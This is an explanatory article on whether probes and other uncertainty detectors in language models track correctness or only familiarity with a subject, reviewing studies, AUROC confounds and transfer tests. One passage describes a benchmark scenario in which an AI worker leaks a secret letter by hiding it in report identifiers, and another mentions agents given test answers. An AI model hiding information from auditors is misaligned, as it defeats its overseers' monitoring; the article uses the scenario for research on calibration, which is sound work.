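If detectors mostly read familiarity, they should catch errors about unfamiliar subjects and miss errors about familiar ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by sorting errors according to how they arise. When a model recalls a fact about a person, its early layers gather information at the tokens of the person's name. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, then carries it to the last token of the prompt, where the upper layers turn it into an answer. Cheang and colleagues blocked the middle step:

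1. Give the model prompts such as "The name of the father of [person] is", covering fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, and record its most probable answer.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong against Wikidata, a public database of facts.
3. Run the prompt again with attention to the person's name blocked, and measure how much the model's output probabilities change.
4. Compare the change for each wrong answer with the average change for right answers. A larger change makes it an associated error, and a smaller one makes it an unassociated error.

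The measure of change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS(P, Q) = ½KL(P‖M) + ½KL(Q‖M), where P and Q are the probabilities before and after blocking and M is their average. The divergence is 0 if blocking the name does not change the probabilities, and it is at most ln 2, about 0.69.

When a model gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, it makes an associated error, because many of its training texts mention him together with that city. Giving Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston is more likely to be an unassociated error. The model has no information about her, so it generates a plausible city, and hiding her name hardly changes the output.

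| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Setting the threshold at the average for right answers is somewhat arbitrary, because reliance on the name is a matter of degree and many right answers must also fall below that average. A lower threshold would have classed more errors as associated.

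Associated errors tend to involve more popular people than unassociated errors do, although the sorting procedure didn't use popularity. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three bins by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular bin, LLaMA's answers were 5% right, 1% associated errors and 94% unassociated errors. In the most popular bin, they were 52% right, 14% associated errors and 34% unassociated errors. In LLaMA's middle layers, the activations for the names were about 5% smaller for unassociated errors than for right answers, but about the same size for associated errors and right answers.

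Cheang and colleagues then trained separate probes for the two types of error, each on 1,000 errors and 1,000 right answers. They also tested two simpler scores that need no activations. The table gives the AUROC for telling each type of error from right answers.

| Score based on | LLaMA: associated | LLaMA: unassociated | Mistral: associated | Mistral: unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
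| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views contain no information about the model, yet on LLaMA's unassociated errors their AUROC is within 0.06 of the best probe's. An AUROC above 0.9 on such errors is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects correctness. The attention probe's 0.92 is also partly a result of how the two error types were defined, since the definition used attention to the name.

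On associated errors, page views and answer probability are no better than guessing, and the probes do only moderately well even though they were trained only on these errors and correct answers. Checking whether several sampled answers agree didn't solve the problem either, scoring 0.62 on LLaMA's associated errors and 0.84 on its unassociated ones.

Training a model to decline questions it would get wrong has the same problem. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 prompts it had answered correctly. On new prompts, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors, but it refused those that had led to associated errors (28%) no more often than those it had answered correctly (29.5%). When it was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate on new ones rose only to 33%.

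### How a pooled score hides the failure

Most evaluations report one AUROC for all errors together. If u is the share of errors that are unassociated, then

pooled AUROC = u × (AUROC on unassociated errors) + (1 − u) × (AUROC on associated errors)

This holds for any single detector, because AUROC compares every wrong answer with the same set of right answers. For LLaMA, u is 7,381 out of 8,787, or 84%. A detector that scores 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.58 on associated ones has a pooled AUROC of 0.84 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.58 = 0.85. Readers who see only the 0.85 could not tell that the detector is nearly useless on one error in six.

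The pooled AUROC also rises very little as the detector improves on associated errors. It would be 0.84 if the detector could not detect them at all and 0.92 if it detected them perfectly.

The mix of errors in use may differ from the mix in the test. In LLaMA's most popular bin, associated errors make up 14 of every 48 errors, or 29%, which would lower the pooled AUROC to 0.81 if the two separate scores stayed the same. Those scores might change, because familiarity varies less within a group of well-known people, so a detector that depends on it would probably do worse on the unassociated errors too. Cheang and colleagues point out that people who mostly ask about popular subjects may encounter many associated errors, which are the errors a detector is most likely to pass as safe.

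### Familiar but unreliable

Recognition of a name and reliable knowledge about it can also develop at different model sizes. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four sizes of the Polish model Bielik about 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 with invented names. Each question asked who the athlete was, and probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. Brzezinka also sampled five answers about each athlete and had a language model mark those about the famous ones, first by a strict standard, then by a lenient one that allowed harmless omissions. An athlete counted as known only if all five answers passed.

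| Model size | Probe's AUROC, famous or invented | Famous athletes right, strict | Famous athletes right, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The probe is almost perfect even on the smallest model, which did not give five fully correct answers about any famous athlete. Small models often identified the athlete correctly and then added false achievements, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some answers failed the strict standard only because they were cut off, but the same steep rise appears under the lenient standard.

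The probe separated famous from obscure real athletes equally well, so it wasn't just detecting that invented names look odd. But names did have some effect, since probes separated obscure athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, even though the models had almost no information about either group.

A fairer test of whether activations show correctness uses only the famous athletes, and its results were inconsistent. On the 11-billion-parameter model, a probe separated athletes with five acceptable answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.929, but only nine athletes were in the second group. On the smallest model, where one threshold split the athletes almost evenly, 23 to 19, the AUROC was 0.584, lower than the 0.677 the same procedure gave on shuffled labels. Brzezinka treats the first result as suggestive and concludes that no reliable signal of correctness has been demonstrated.

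Semantic entropy appeared to predict errors better, with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 on the three larger models. But that test included all 126 athletes, so familiarity could again have raised the scores. The 11-billion-parameter model was counted as right on 19 athletes and wrong on 107. If it was counted as wrong on all the obscure and invented athletes, 84 of the 107 were unfamiliar and 23 were famous. A detector that only separated famous athletes from the rest would then have an AUROC of (84 + ½ × 23)/107 = 0.89, slightly above semantic entropy's 0.872. The result therefore doesn't show that semantic entropy detects errors about famous athletes, where the activation scores had struggled.

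A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), shows how much a probe for familiarity alone can look like an error detector. It covers 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, spread evenly over ten levels of Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented ones. Brzezinka trained probes only to tell real names from invented ones, without any labels for right or wrong answers. On new real names, the probe for Bielik-11B still predicted the model's errors with an AUROC of 0.764, compared with 0.805 for semantic entropy. For PLLuM-12B, another model adapted to Polish, the figures were 0.722 and 0.782.

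On Gemma-4-12B the same kind of probe scored 0.409, worse than guessing. That model often declined to answer about unfamiliar people, and the judge marked most refusals as correct. The low score reflects the labels more than the probe, but it still illustrates that a familiarity detector scores well only when unfamiliar subjects produce wrong answers.

### Is correctness readable beyond familiarity?

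The best way to rule out familiarity with the subject is to compare different answers to the same question. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out* (2025), using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from a model, added the correct answer if it was missing, and scored every answer. Their measure, K, is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer gets the higher confidence score. Both answers in a pair concern the same subject, so a detector that measures only familiarity with the subject can't distinguish them.

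Gekhman and colleagues also changed how they trained the probe. Each question-answer pair falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the given answer is right. In ordinary training data, most right answers come from questions the model knows and most wrong ones from questions it doesn't. A probe can then learn to detect whether the model knows the answer instead of whether the given answer is right. They describe this as a risk but didn't measure how much it matters in practice.

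Their alternative, knowledge-aware probing, uses only questions that the model mostly knows:

1. Keep the questions for which the model's most probable answer is right.
2. Use that answer as the right example.
3. Sample more answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, until the model produces a wrong one.
4. Train the probe to separate the two from the activations for the question and answer together.

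The resulting probe had a higher average K than any of the scores based on output probabilities, including P(True), for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best of those scores, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In one example, Gemma had to say which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus whose model name, B58, is also the name of a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, yet the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", above all four wrong ones. On about 9% of questions, the probe put the correct answer first even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

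This is good evidence that activations can contain information about correctness beyond familiarity with the subject. Familiarity with the answer could still be a confound, since the right author or record label may be better known than the wrong ones, but it doesn't easily explain the Volvo example, where the wrong answer is also a famous company.

Such a probe might not catch most associated errors. The wrong answers in its training data were slips the model made at high temperature on questions it could normally answer. In many associated errors, the model may have learned the false connection and nothing that contradicts it. A probe can help only if the model has also stored something that favours the right answer, as Gemma apparently had for the Volvo bus.

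The probes of Cheang and colleagues give weaker evidence in the same direction. The best scored 0.69 on LLaMA's associated errors, with a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.72, while page views did no better than chance. So something in the activations separated these errors from right answers, but it may not have been correctness. For example, if the model gets dates of birth wrong more often than the names of spouses, a probe could gain a few points just by detecting the type of question.

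### Controls for questions with answers

The simplest control is to match questions on popularity. Researchers pair each wrong answer with a right answer about a subject that has a similar number of page views, then calculate AUROC from those pairs alone. In the opening example of 100 people, matching would reduce the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.50, showing that the detector tracks familiarity rather than correctness.

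However, page views measure public interest, which can differ from a model's familiarity. In Brzezinka's follow-up, the familiarity score correlated with page views at 0.57 for Bielik-11B but only 0.09 for Gemma-4-12B. For Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B, familiarity still predicted errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and subject area. A detector could therefore pass a test matched on page views by detecting differences in familiarity that page views don't capture.

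Researchers can reduce this problem by also matching on a familiarity probe, trained on famous and invented names as in the Polish studies. This added control may be too strict. If the familiarity probe picks up some information about correctness, matching on it removes part of the signal the detector is supposed to find. Reporting results under both kinds of matching would show how much the results depend on this choice.

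Controlling only for subject area leaves much of the confound in place. Seo and colleagues tested probes on subject areas absent from the training data. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC of a probe on LLaMA-3-8B fell from 0.888 to 0.703, still 13 points above a small separate model given only the question. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference to LLaMA's awareness of its own knowledge, but it could equally come from LLaMA's familiarity with particular names, which the separate model has no access to.

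Whatever the method of matching, researchers should report AUROC separately for each level of popularity, and for associated and unassociated errors where they can block attention. They also need enough questions in all four combinations of familiarity and correctness, because a detector of familiarity and a detector of error give the same scores in two of them:

| Subject and answer | Detector of familiarity | Detector of error |
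|---|---|---|
| Familiar, right | Low uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
| Familiar, wrong | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
| Unfamiliar, right | High uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
| Unfamiliar, wrong | High uncertainty | High uncertainty |

Ordinary test sets consist mainly of examples from the first and last rows. Filling the middle rows can take many questions. LLaMA answered only 5% of questions in the least popular bin correctly, so collecting 200 correct answers would take about 4,000 questions. Putting the missing fact about an obscure person in the prompt takes fewer questions, but the model is then reading the answer instead of recalling it, and its activations may differ for that reason.

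Once all four groups contain examples, researchers can estimate the effects of error and unfamiliarity separately. Suppose a detector's average uncertainty scores, in the order of the table, are 0.15, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.75. A wrong answer raises the score by 0.05 whether or not the subject is familiar, and an unfamiliar subject raises it by 0.55 whether or not the answer is right. This detector responds slightly to errors but mostly to unfamiliarity.

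### A famous dilemma and an obscure one

A detector that measures familiarity instead of uncertainty could do more damage on value questions than on trivia. Models usually get unfamiliar trivia questions wrong, so high uncertainty on those questions tends to be appropriate. But the most disputed moral questions are often the most discussed. The detector would give low uncertainty to assisted dying and high uncertainty to an obscure question on which nearly everyone would agree, such as whether a beekeeper should warn a neighbour with a severe allergy before moving hives to the fence.

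Researchers could test for this by comparing a famous dilemma with an obscure one that has the same structure. An obscure counterpart to the trolley problem might have flood water rushing down a drainage tunnel towards five workers, with an engineer who can open a gate and send it down another tunnel, where one person is working. The numbers are the same, both threats already exist, and the death of the one person is a side effect of saving the five. The test would run as follows:

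1. Write several obscure counterparts for each of about twenty famous dilemmas, with similar length and equally plain wording.
2. Ask people to judge the famous and obscure versions separately, and keep the pairs on which they divide in about the same way.
3. Ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether it recognises each case. Drop counterparts that it identifies as a disguised version of the famous dilemma.
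4. Record the detector's score for each version under one wording.
5. Put each version to the model in about twenty other wordings and record how often its answer changes.

The last step is necessary because fame can affect the model's view as well as the detector. The model was trained on many arguments about the trolley problem and may have a more settled view of it. In that case, a lower uncertainty score on the famous version would be accurate if the detector is meant to measure how stable the model's view is.

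| Detector's score | Answers equally stable on both versions | Answers more stable on the famous version |
|---|---|---|
| Same on both | No sign that the score depends on familiarity | The score misses a real difference in stability |
| Lower on the famous version | The score probably depends on familiarity | Familiarity and stability both explain the result |
| Higher on the famous version | The score may reflect the dilemma's reputation for being hard | The score moves in the wrong direction for a measure of stability |

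If the scores are claimed to measure the expected human split, they should be the same in both columns, because the researchers kept only pairs on which people split the same way.

Twenty famous dilemmas are enough to detect a fairly large effect. If the difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.15 across dilemmas, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about 0.07. Writing more counterparts for each dilemma would reduce the noise from individual counterparts, but wouldn't make up for having few famous dilemmas.

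A detector that always gave the same score would pass this comparison, as it would pass paraphrase checks. A more informative test compares famous dilemmas on which the model's answer keeps changing with obscure ones on which it never changes. A detector of stability should give the famous dilemmas higher uncertainty, while a detector of familiarity should give the obscure ones higher uncertainty. These two groups correspond to the two middle rows in the table for factual questions, and the beekeeper's question is the kind that would belong in one of them.

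If the model's answers are more stable on nearly all the famous dilemmas, researchers could create familiarity themselves. They would write many obscure dilemmas, choose half at random, and train a copy of the model on many texts that describe the chosen dilemmas without arguing for either side. Choosing at random makes the two halves alike on average in everything except the extra training. If, after training, the uncertainty scores fell for the chosen half while the model's answers changed as often as before, familiarity would be the likely cause of the drop.

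The same comparison works for forecasts. A researcher could pair a presidential election with a little-known regional one and give the model the same polling lead, number of polls and time until the vote for each. The researcher would also check past polling errors to confirm that the two leads are equally reliable. If the model then assigns the same probability to both forecasts, a detector that estimates the chance of error should give them similar scores.

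## Testing on questions with known answers or known odds

The most common way around a missing answer key is to test a detector on questions that have one and then use it on questions that don't. This works only if the relation between the activations and the target stays the same across the two kinds of question. If some pattern of activations goes with a 30% chance of error on trivia, it has to go with a 30% chance of error on advice too. (A detector that only ranks answers needs less. Patterns that go with more errors on trivia must also go with more errors on advice.)

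The condition can fail in at least three ways:

- **The probe relies on a shortcut.** It may have learned to detect familiarity, for example, which goes with correctness on trivia but may not elsewhere.
- **The signal moves.** A model may represent doubt about a date and doubt about a proof along different directions in its activations, and a probe reads only the direction it learned.
- **The target changes.** A probe that learned to estimate the chance of error has nothing to estimate on a value question with no agreed answer.

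Testing a detector on new kinds of checkable questions can show that it relies on a shortcut or that its signal shifts between kinds of questions, because either problem will lower its performance. These tests can't reveal a change in the target, meaning what the detector is supposed to measure, because the target is the same for all checkable questions.

### Early failures on new datasets

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) found that probes trained to spot hallucinations in some tasks didn't work on others. It suggested that each probe might have overfitted to quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks at once could help, or that there might be no consistent signal to find. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and its accuracy on other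 datasets was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes on each of ten datasets, including trivia, maths, film reviews and common-sense reasoning, and tested them on the other nine. Most of the probes' results were better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5), but a simple output score based on the least probable token in the answer did about as well in nearly every case. The probes beat it mainly when the training and test datasets called for similar skills, such as recalling facts.

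The test also favored the probes in two ways. Orgad and colleagues counted an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, because they reasoned that a reversed signal is still a signal, and they chose the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset. Neither is possible without known answers, so these probes would probably do worse in real use.

### Transfer under matched conditions

Studies of probes usually differ in their features, labels, prompts and models at once, so it's hard to tell which choice helps a probe transfer. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of feature under the same conditions, using seven datasets of short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on four of the features. The first column averages five models, while the other two cover only Qwen-3-8B, so small differences between the first column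 and the rest mean little.

| Feature | Same dataset | Another dataset, same format | Another format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Activations averaged over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Internal variance consists of three numbers, two that summarise how much the activations differ between layers and one that measures the entropy of the output. It's the weakest of the four within a dataset but by far the best across formats. A probe has far fewer ways to learn the quirks of one format from three numbers than from a feature with thousands of dimensions.

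One of those three numbers, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.529 within datasets but 0.661 across formats. This is strange, because a detector shouldn't improve when the questions become less like its training data. Srey and colleagues explain that a probe on a single number mostly learns whether high values mean the answer is right or wrong, and sometimes learns this backwards. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be luck.

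Linear probes also generally did better on new datasets than small neural networks, although the networks improved some weak features. In comparisons within datasets, Srey and colleagues found that training labels from an LLM judge gave better probes than labels from word overlap, and that asking for a direct answer usually worked better than asking for a sentence of reasoning first. Most of the benefit of labelled data came from the first 128 to 256 examples, so a shortage of labels probably doesn't limit these probes.

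They then trained probes on all seven datasets together, about 7,000 responses, and applied them to single claims in longer texts about people, books, cities and other subjects. This is close to what a user of a detector would do. The table gives the average AUROC over eight subject areas.

| Score | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on last-token activations | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
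| Probe on internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| Semantic entropy, no training | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Srey and colleagues conclude that pretrained probes are a practical starting point where no labels exist, which seems fair. But internal variance includes output entropy, which does just as well alone, so the two numbers from the activations appear to add nothing here. As in the work of Orgad and colleagues, the signal that still works on new questions is mostly already in the output probabilities. The weak results for raw activations also suggest that training on several tasks at once, the remedy proposed in 2023, isn't enough by itself.

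These figures are rough because a language model marked the claims in all eight areas without any reference evidence. Some areas also had few errors. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were false.

### Predicting whether code and agents will succeed

Software tests can check programs automatically, which makes code convenient for studying transfer. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) used a model's activations before it had written anything to predict whether its program would pass. On 444 tasks from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for predictions based on prompt length. All the training and test tasks came from this benchmark, so the result does not test transfer to other benchmarks.

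Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, transferred probes between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, whose tasks are more practical. They had a model write programs and then output a yes-or-no verdict on whether each was correct. One probe predicted whether the program would pass its tests, and another predicted whether the model's verdict was right. The second probe is closer to an uncertainty detector. The table gives the AUROC on BigCodeBench for Qwen3-Coder-30B.

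| Probe predicts | Trained on BigCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the program passes | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| Whether the model's verdict is right | 0.639 | 0.480 |

The probe for the program transfers well between benchmarks, but the probe for the verdict does not transfer at all. Campos and colleagues attribute much of the successful transfer to the probe detecting problems that the model tends to fail. When they changed the programming language instead, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 among programs written for the same problem. A user could therefore use such a detector to identify hard questions, but not to decide which answer to trust.

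They also tried restricting the probe to a part of the activations that controls the verdict. To find it, they searched for six dimensions whose values, when copied from one program's activations into another's, also transfer the verdict. When the programming language changed, the AUROC of an ordinary probe for Qwen3-Coder's verdicts fell from 0.761 to 0.668, while that of a probe on the six dimensions fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. Random sets of six dimensions did much worse, so the small number of dimensions doesn't explain the result. The method is promising, but it had no advantage with a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

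Agent tasks are less like trivia questions, because the model acts over many steps and sees the results. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) studied three coding models that solved tasks by running shell commands, database queries or Python code. Its main probe averages the activations at the end of each action and predicts whether the whole task will succeed. The probe's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the nine combinations of model and environment, and in eight it beat a classifier based on token probabilities over the course of the task.

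This is good evidence that activations can predict success on long tasks. Mammen and colleagues tested each probe only in the environment that supplied its training data, so the results aren't evidence that the probes transfer to other environments. Unlike a model that gives someone advice, an agent also receives error messages as it works, so the probe may partly detect that something has already gone wrong.

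### Questions where the right confidence is 60%

Another limitation of testing on right-or-wrong questions is that all the uncertainty on them is epistemic. A detector trained only on such questions may classify all uncertainty as a fault, even on open questions where someone with all the available information should still be unsure.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbabilityBench*, wrote questions for which the right probability is known exactly. They did so by inventing small worlds and specifying every chance in them:

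1. Choose some hidden factors and the probability of each combination.
2. Write a rule that decides the outcome from the factors.
3. Write a memo that reveals some of the factors and leaves out the rest.
4. Add up the probabilities of all the combinations that would produce this memo, and find the share in which the outcome is "yes".

One of the three worlds concerns an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter. Each report it writes has an identifier of 16 random letters. Half the time, the worker replaces the letter at a certain position with the secret one. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of the eight letters from a to h, and sees an h at that position. If the worker leaked the secret, the letter there was certain to be between a and h. If it didn't, the chance of a letter in that range was 8 in 26. The two cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability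 of a leak is 1/(1 + 8/26) = 26/34, or about 0.76. The other worlds concern whether a journal accepts a paper and whether a company defaults on its debts.

Testing against real outcomes takes many cases, but when researchers know the right probability, one case is enough to measure the error. A model also can't improve its score by memorising the outcomes. If the right probability of acceptance is 0.86, a model that says "reject" because it has seen that the paper was rejected scores 0.14 on expected accuracy. Dai and colleagues gave some agents access to the test answers. These agents often reached perfect accuracy on the recorded outcomes but stayed below the best possible expected accuracy.

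The study tested 16 models, half ordinary language models and half "decision models", which are built to return probabilities. Each model saw 25 example memos with their outcomes, then gave probabilities for new memos. Answers were scored by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the right probability. Of the three worlds, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two.

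More examples didn't always help. On peer review, going from no examples to 50 improved the divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203 but worsened GPT-5.6 Luna's from 0.199 to 0.411. For scale, a prediction of 50% has a divergence of 0.19 when the right answer is 80% and 0.41 when it is 92%.

Dai and colleagues scored stated probabilities and didn't look at activations, but their worlds would suit a test of detectors because both parts of the uncertainty are known. Tomov and colleagues had to estimate the right spread of answers from Wikipedia counts. The output of a detector of epistemic uncertainty should rise with the divergence and not depend on the entropy of the right probabilities.

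Researchers can also use the worlds to show the same case with more or less information. In the leak example, the chance that "yes" is wrong is 4% if the auditor knows the exact letter, 13% if the range has four letters and 24% if it has eight. The three memos are otherwise identical, so a rise in the score can't be explained by how familiar the subject is. But researchers would have to tell the model which position to look at, or the score would also reflect the model's failure to work out the rule.

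Invented worlds may be too tidy to represent real questions. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses real data on American health, company funding and jobs. The benchmark has 178 statistics about groups defined by randomly chosen conditions, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above some level. Such a figure can be calculated from the data but has probably never been published, so a model has to estimate it.

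The models gave a probability distribution for each question. Renda and colleagues compared the centre of each distribution with an estimate from a few records drawn at random from the same group. The table shows how often o4-mini, one of the best of the six models, was closer to the truth than the sample estimate.

| Data | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 74% | 38% |
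| Company funding | 51% | 51% |
| Jobs | 37% | 9% |

The models' uncertainty tracked their errors reasonably well on health questions, but not consistently on questions about funding or jobs. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The variation between subjects matters more for detectors, because a good result in one field can't replace a test in another.

With this method, researchers know the answer to each question, or a close estimate of it, but unlike with ProbabilityBench, they don't know the right uncertainty. They can only check whether wide distributions go with large errors over many questions. The selection of questions also puts the models at a slight disadvantage. Renda and colleagues kept only conditions that moved the average by at least 5%, so a model that sensibly guessed close to the overall average would look overconfident.

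### Planting uncertainty in a model

Researchers could also control what a small model learns by inventing facts and training it on texts that state some of them often and others rarely. They could then check whether a detector's scores indicate more uncertainty about the rarer facts.

The closest published design is in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024). It gave a model invented facts in 15, 6 or 1 different wordings, then trained it to answer with "I'm sure the answer is", "I think it might be" or "I don't know, my guess is", respectively. The aim was to teach the model to express uncertainty, but the same facts would also work for testing a detector.

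Other recent work describes methods that could help in building such tests. *The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because nobody can easily estimate how often a real fact appears in training data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates ordinary-looking names from the letter patterns of real ones and removes any that match existing words. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains small models on false answers to the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and measures the probability of every candidate answer. The software repeats each sum a fixed number of times, but a researcher could vary the number.

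Varying frequency alone would be a mistake, because a detector of familiarity would pass. The design needs a second variable, which is how far the texts agree with each other. Suppose the texts are about the founders of invented towns:

| Texts about the town | All name one founder | 60% name one founder, 40% another |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Familiar, settled | Familiar, disputed |
| 5 | Unfamiliar, settled | Unfamiliar, disputed |

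If the detector measures how divided the model is between answers, it should score higher on familiar towns the texts disagree about than on familiar towns they agree about. A detector that measures familiarity would give both the same low score. Training can make a model certain of the majority answer even when 40% of the texts disagree, which would make a low score accurate, so researchers should also sample the model's answers to check what it learned.

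Again, the results may not transfer. A detector might work well on planted uncertainty because a short burst of training leaves an unusually clear trace, but miss uncertainty learned from trillions of words because it looks different. A failure would be more informative than a pass, because a detector that can't find uncertainty under these conditions is unlikely to find it elsewhere.

### A graded transfer test

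Most transfer studies report an average over whatever datasets were to hand. A better test would ask how performance changes as the questions get further from the training data, and whether it gives out before reaching the questions that nobody can mark. Srey and colleagues come closest, with their steps from the same dataset to another dataset, another format and open-ended text. A fuller version would run as follows:

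1. Collect many types of markable question, such as trivia, contract law, drug doses, leak memos and next week's football results.
2. Train the detector on a few types. Fix the layer, the threshold and the direction of the score using those types alone.
3. Measure how far each remaining type lies from the training types, for example by the distance between their average activations. The measure mustn't use marks, because the unmarkable questions need a place on the same scale.
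4. Test the detector on each remaining type, and compare it with output entropy and with a probe trained on that type.
5. Plot the results against distance.

The comparison with a probe trained on the same type is necessary because some types are harder for any detector. Campos and colleagues provide an example. When their probe for program correctness moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench, its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.656, which looks like a collapse. But a probe trained on BigCodeBench reached only 0.688. A fairer measure is

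share retained = (AUROC after transfer − 0.5) / (AUROC of a probe trained on that type − 0.5)

which gives 0.156/0.188, or 83%. In the opposite direction the share was only 57%, although the distance between two benchmarks is the same both ways. Distance can't be the whole explanation, then, and researchers should expect a scatter of points and not a smooth curve.

Here is an invented result for two detectors:

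| Question type | Distance | Detector A retains | Detector B retains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia from another source | 1 | 95% | 88% |
| Drug doses | 2 | 80% | 90% |
| Contract law | 3 | 45% | 85% |
| Next month's elections | 4 | 10% | 87% |
| Elections in 2035 | 5 | – | – |

Detector A has nearly failed by distance 4, so it shouldn't be used at distance 5. Detector B shows no decline, which is some reason to trust it at distance 5.

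How strongly test results support trusting a detector on other types of question depends on the number of types tested, not the number of questions. Suppose a detector passes on eight held-out types with a thousand questions each. Even if those eight were a random sample of all types, the detector could still fail on up to about 31% of types (at 95% confidence, since 0.69⁸ is about 0.05). They aren't a random sample, because researchers chose them for being easy to mark.

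### Why a flat curve doesn't reach value judgements

A flat curve is useful evidence when the question is about an election in 2035. The detector's target is the same as for next month's election, because both forecasts will turn out right or wrong. They differ only in when they can be checked. The same goes for facts that nobody can check and for factual claims within advice.

The curve shows how the detector responds to changes in subject, format and difficulty, but not how it responds to value judgements, because every question on the curve has a known answer. Adding more types of question with known answers doesn't solve this, and neither does finding that value questions lie close to the training data. A moral question can resemble a legal one in wording and activations and still have no agreed answer.

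Suppose one probe estimates the chance that an answer is wrong and another estimates the chance that most educated people would reject it. The two could give nearly identical scores on trivia, law and drug doses, and so produce the same flat curve, even if they differed completely on assisted dying. A researcher couldn't tell from the curve which probe they had built. The experiment by Canavan and colleagues suggests that this worry is realistic, since some of their methods ranked maths solutions well but scored political opinions as if they were plainly true or false.

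The right confidence on a question with known odds can be 60%, but testing a detector on such questions still doesn't show that it works where there is no ground truth. In a memo about peer review, 60% means that 60% of papers matching the description are accepted, but there is no comparable set of cases in which assisted dying is permissible 60% of the time.

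## Estimating accuracy from agreement among several detectors

Researchers can also run several detectors on the same unmarked answers and see where they agree. If three detectors with unrelated weaknesses keep flagging the same answers, those answers probably share something that all three detect. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate each detector's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone.

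### Medical tests without a perfect reference

The idea comes from medicine, where many diseases have no perfect test. Doctors confirm melioidosis, a bacterial infection, by growing the bacterium from a patient's sample, but this culture test misses many infected patients. If researchers judged a new test against culture, every infection that the new test caught and culture missed would count as a false alarm.

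*The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco, 2016) gives formulas for this distortion. Suppose 10% of people have a disease, and the reference test detects 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. A new test that really detects 90% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would appear to detect only 56% of cases.

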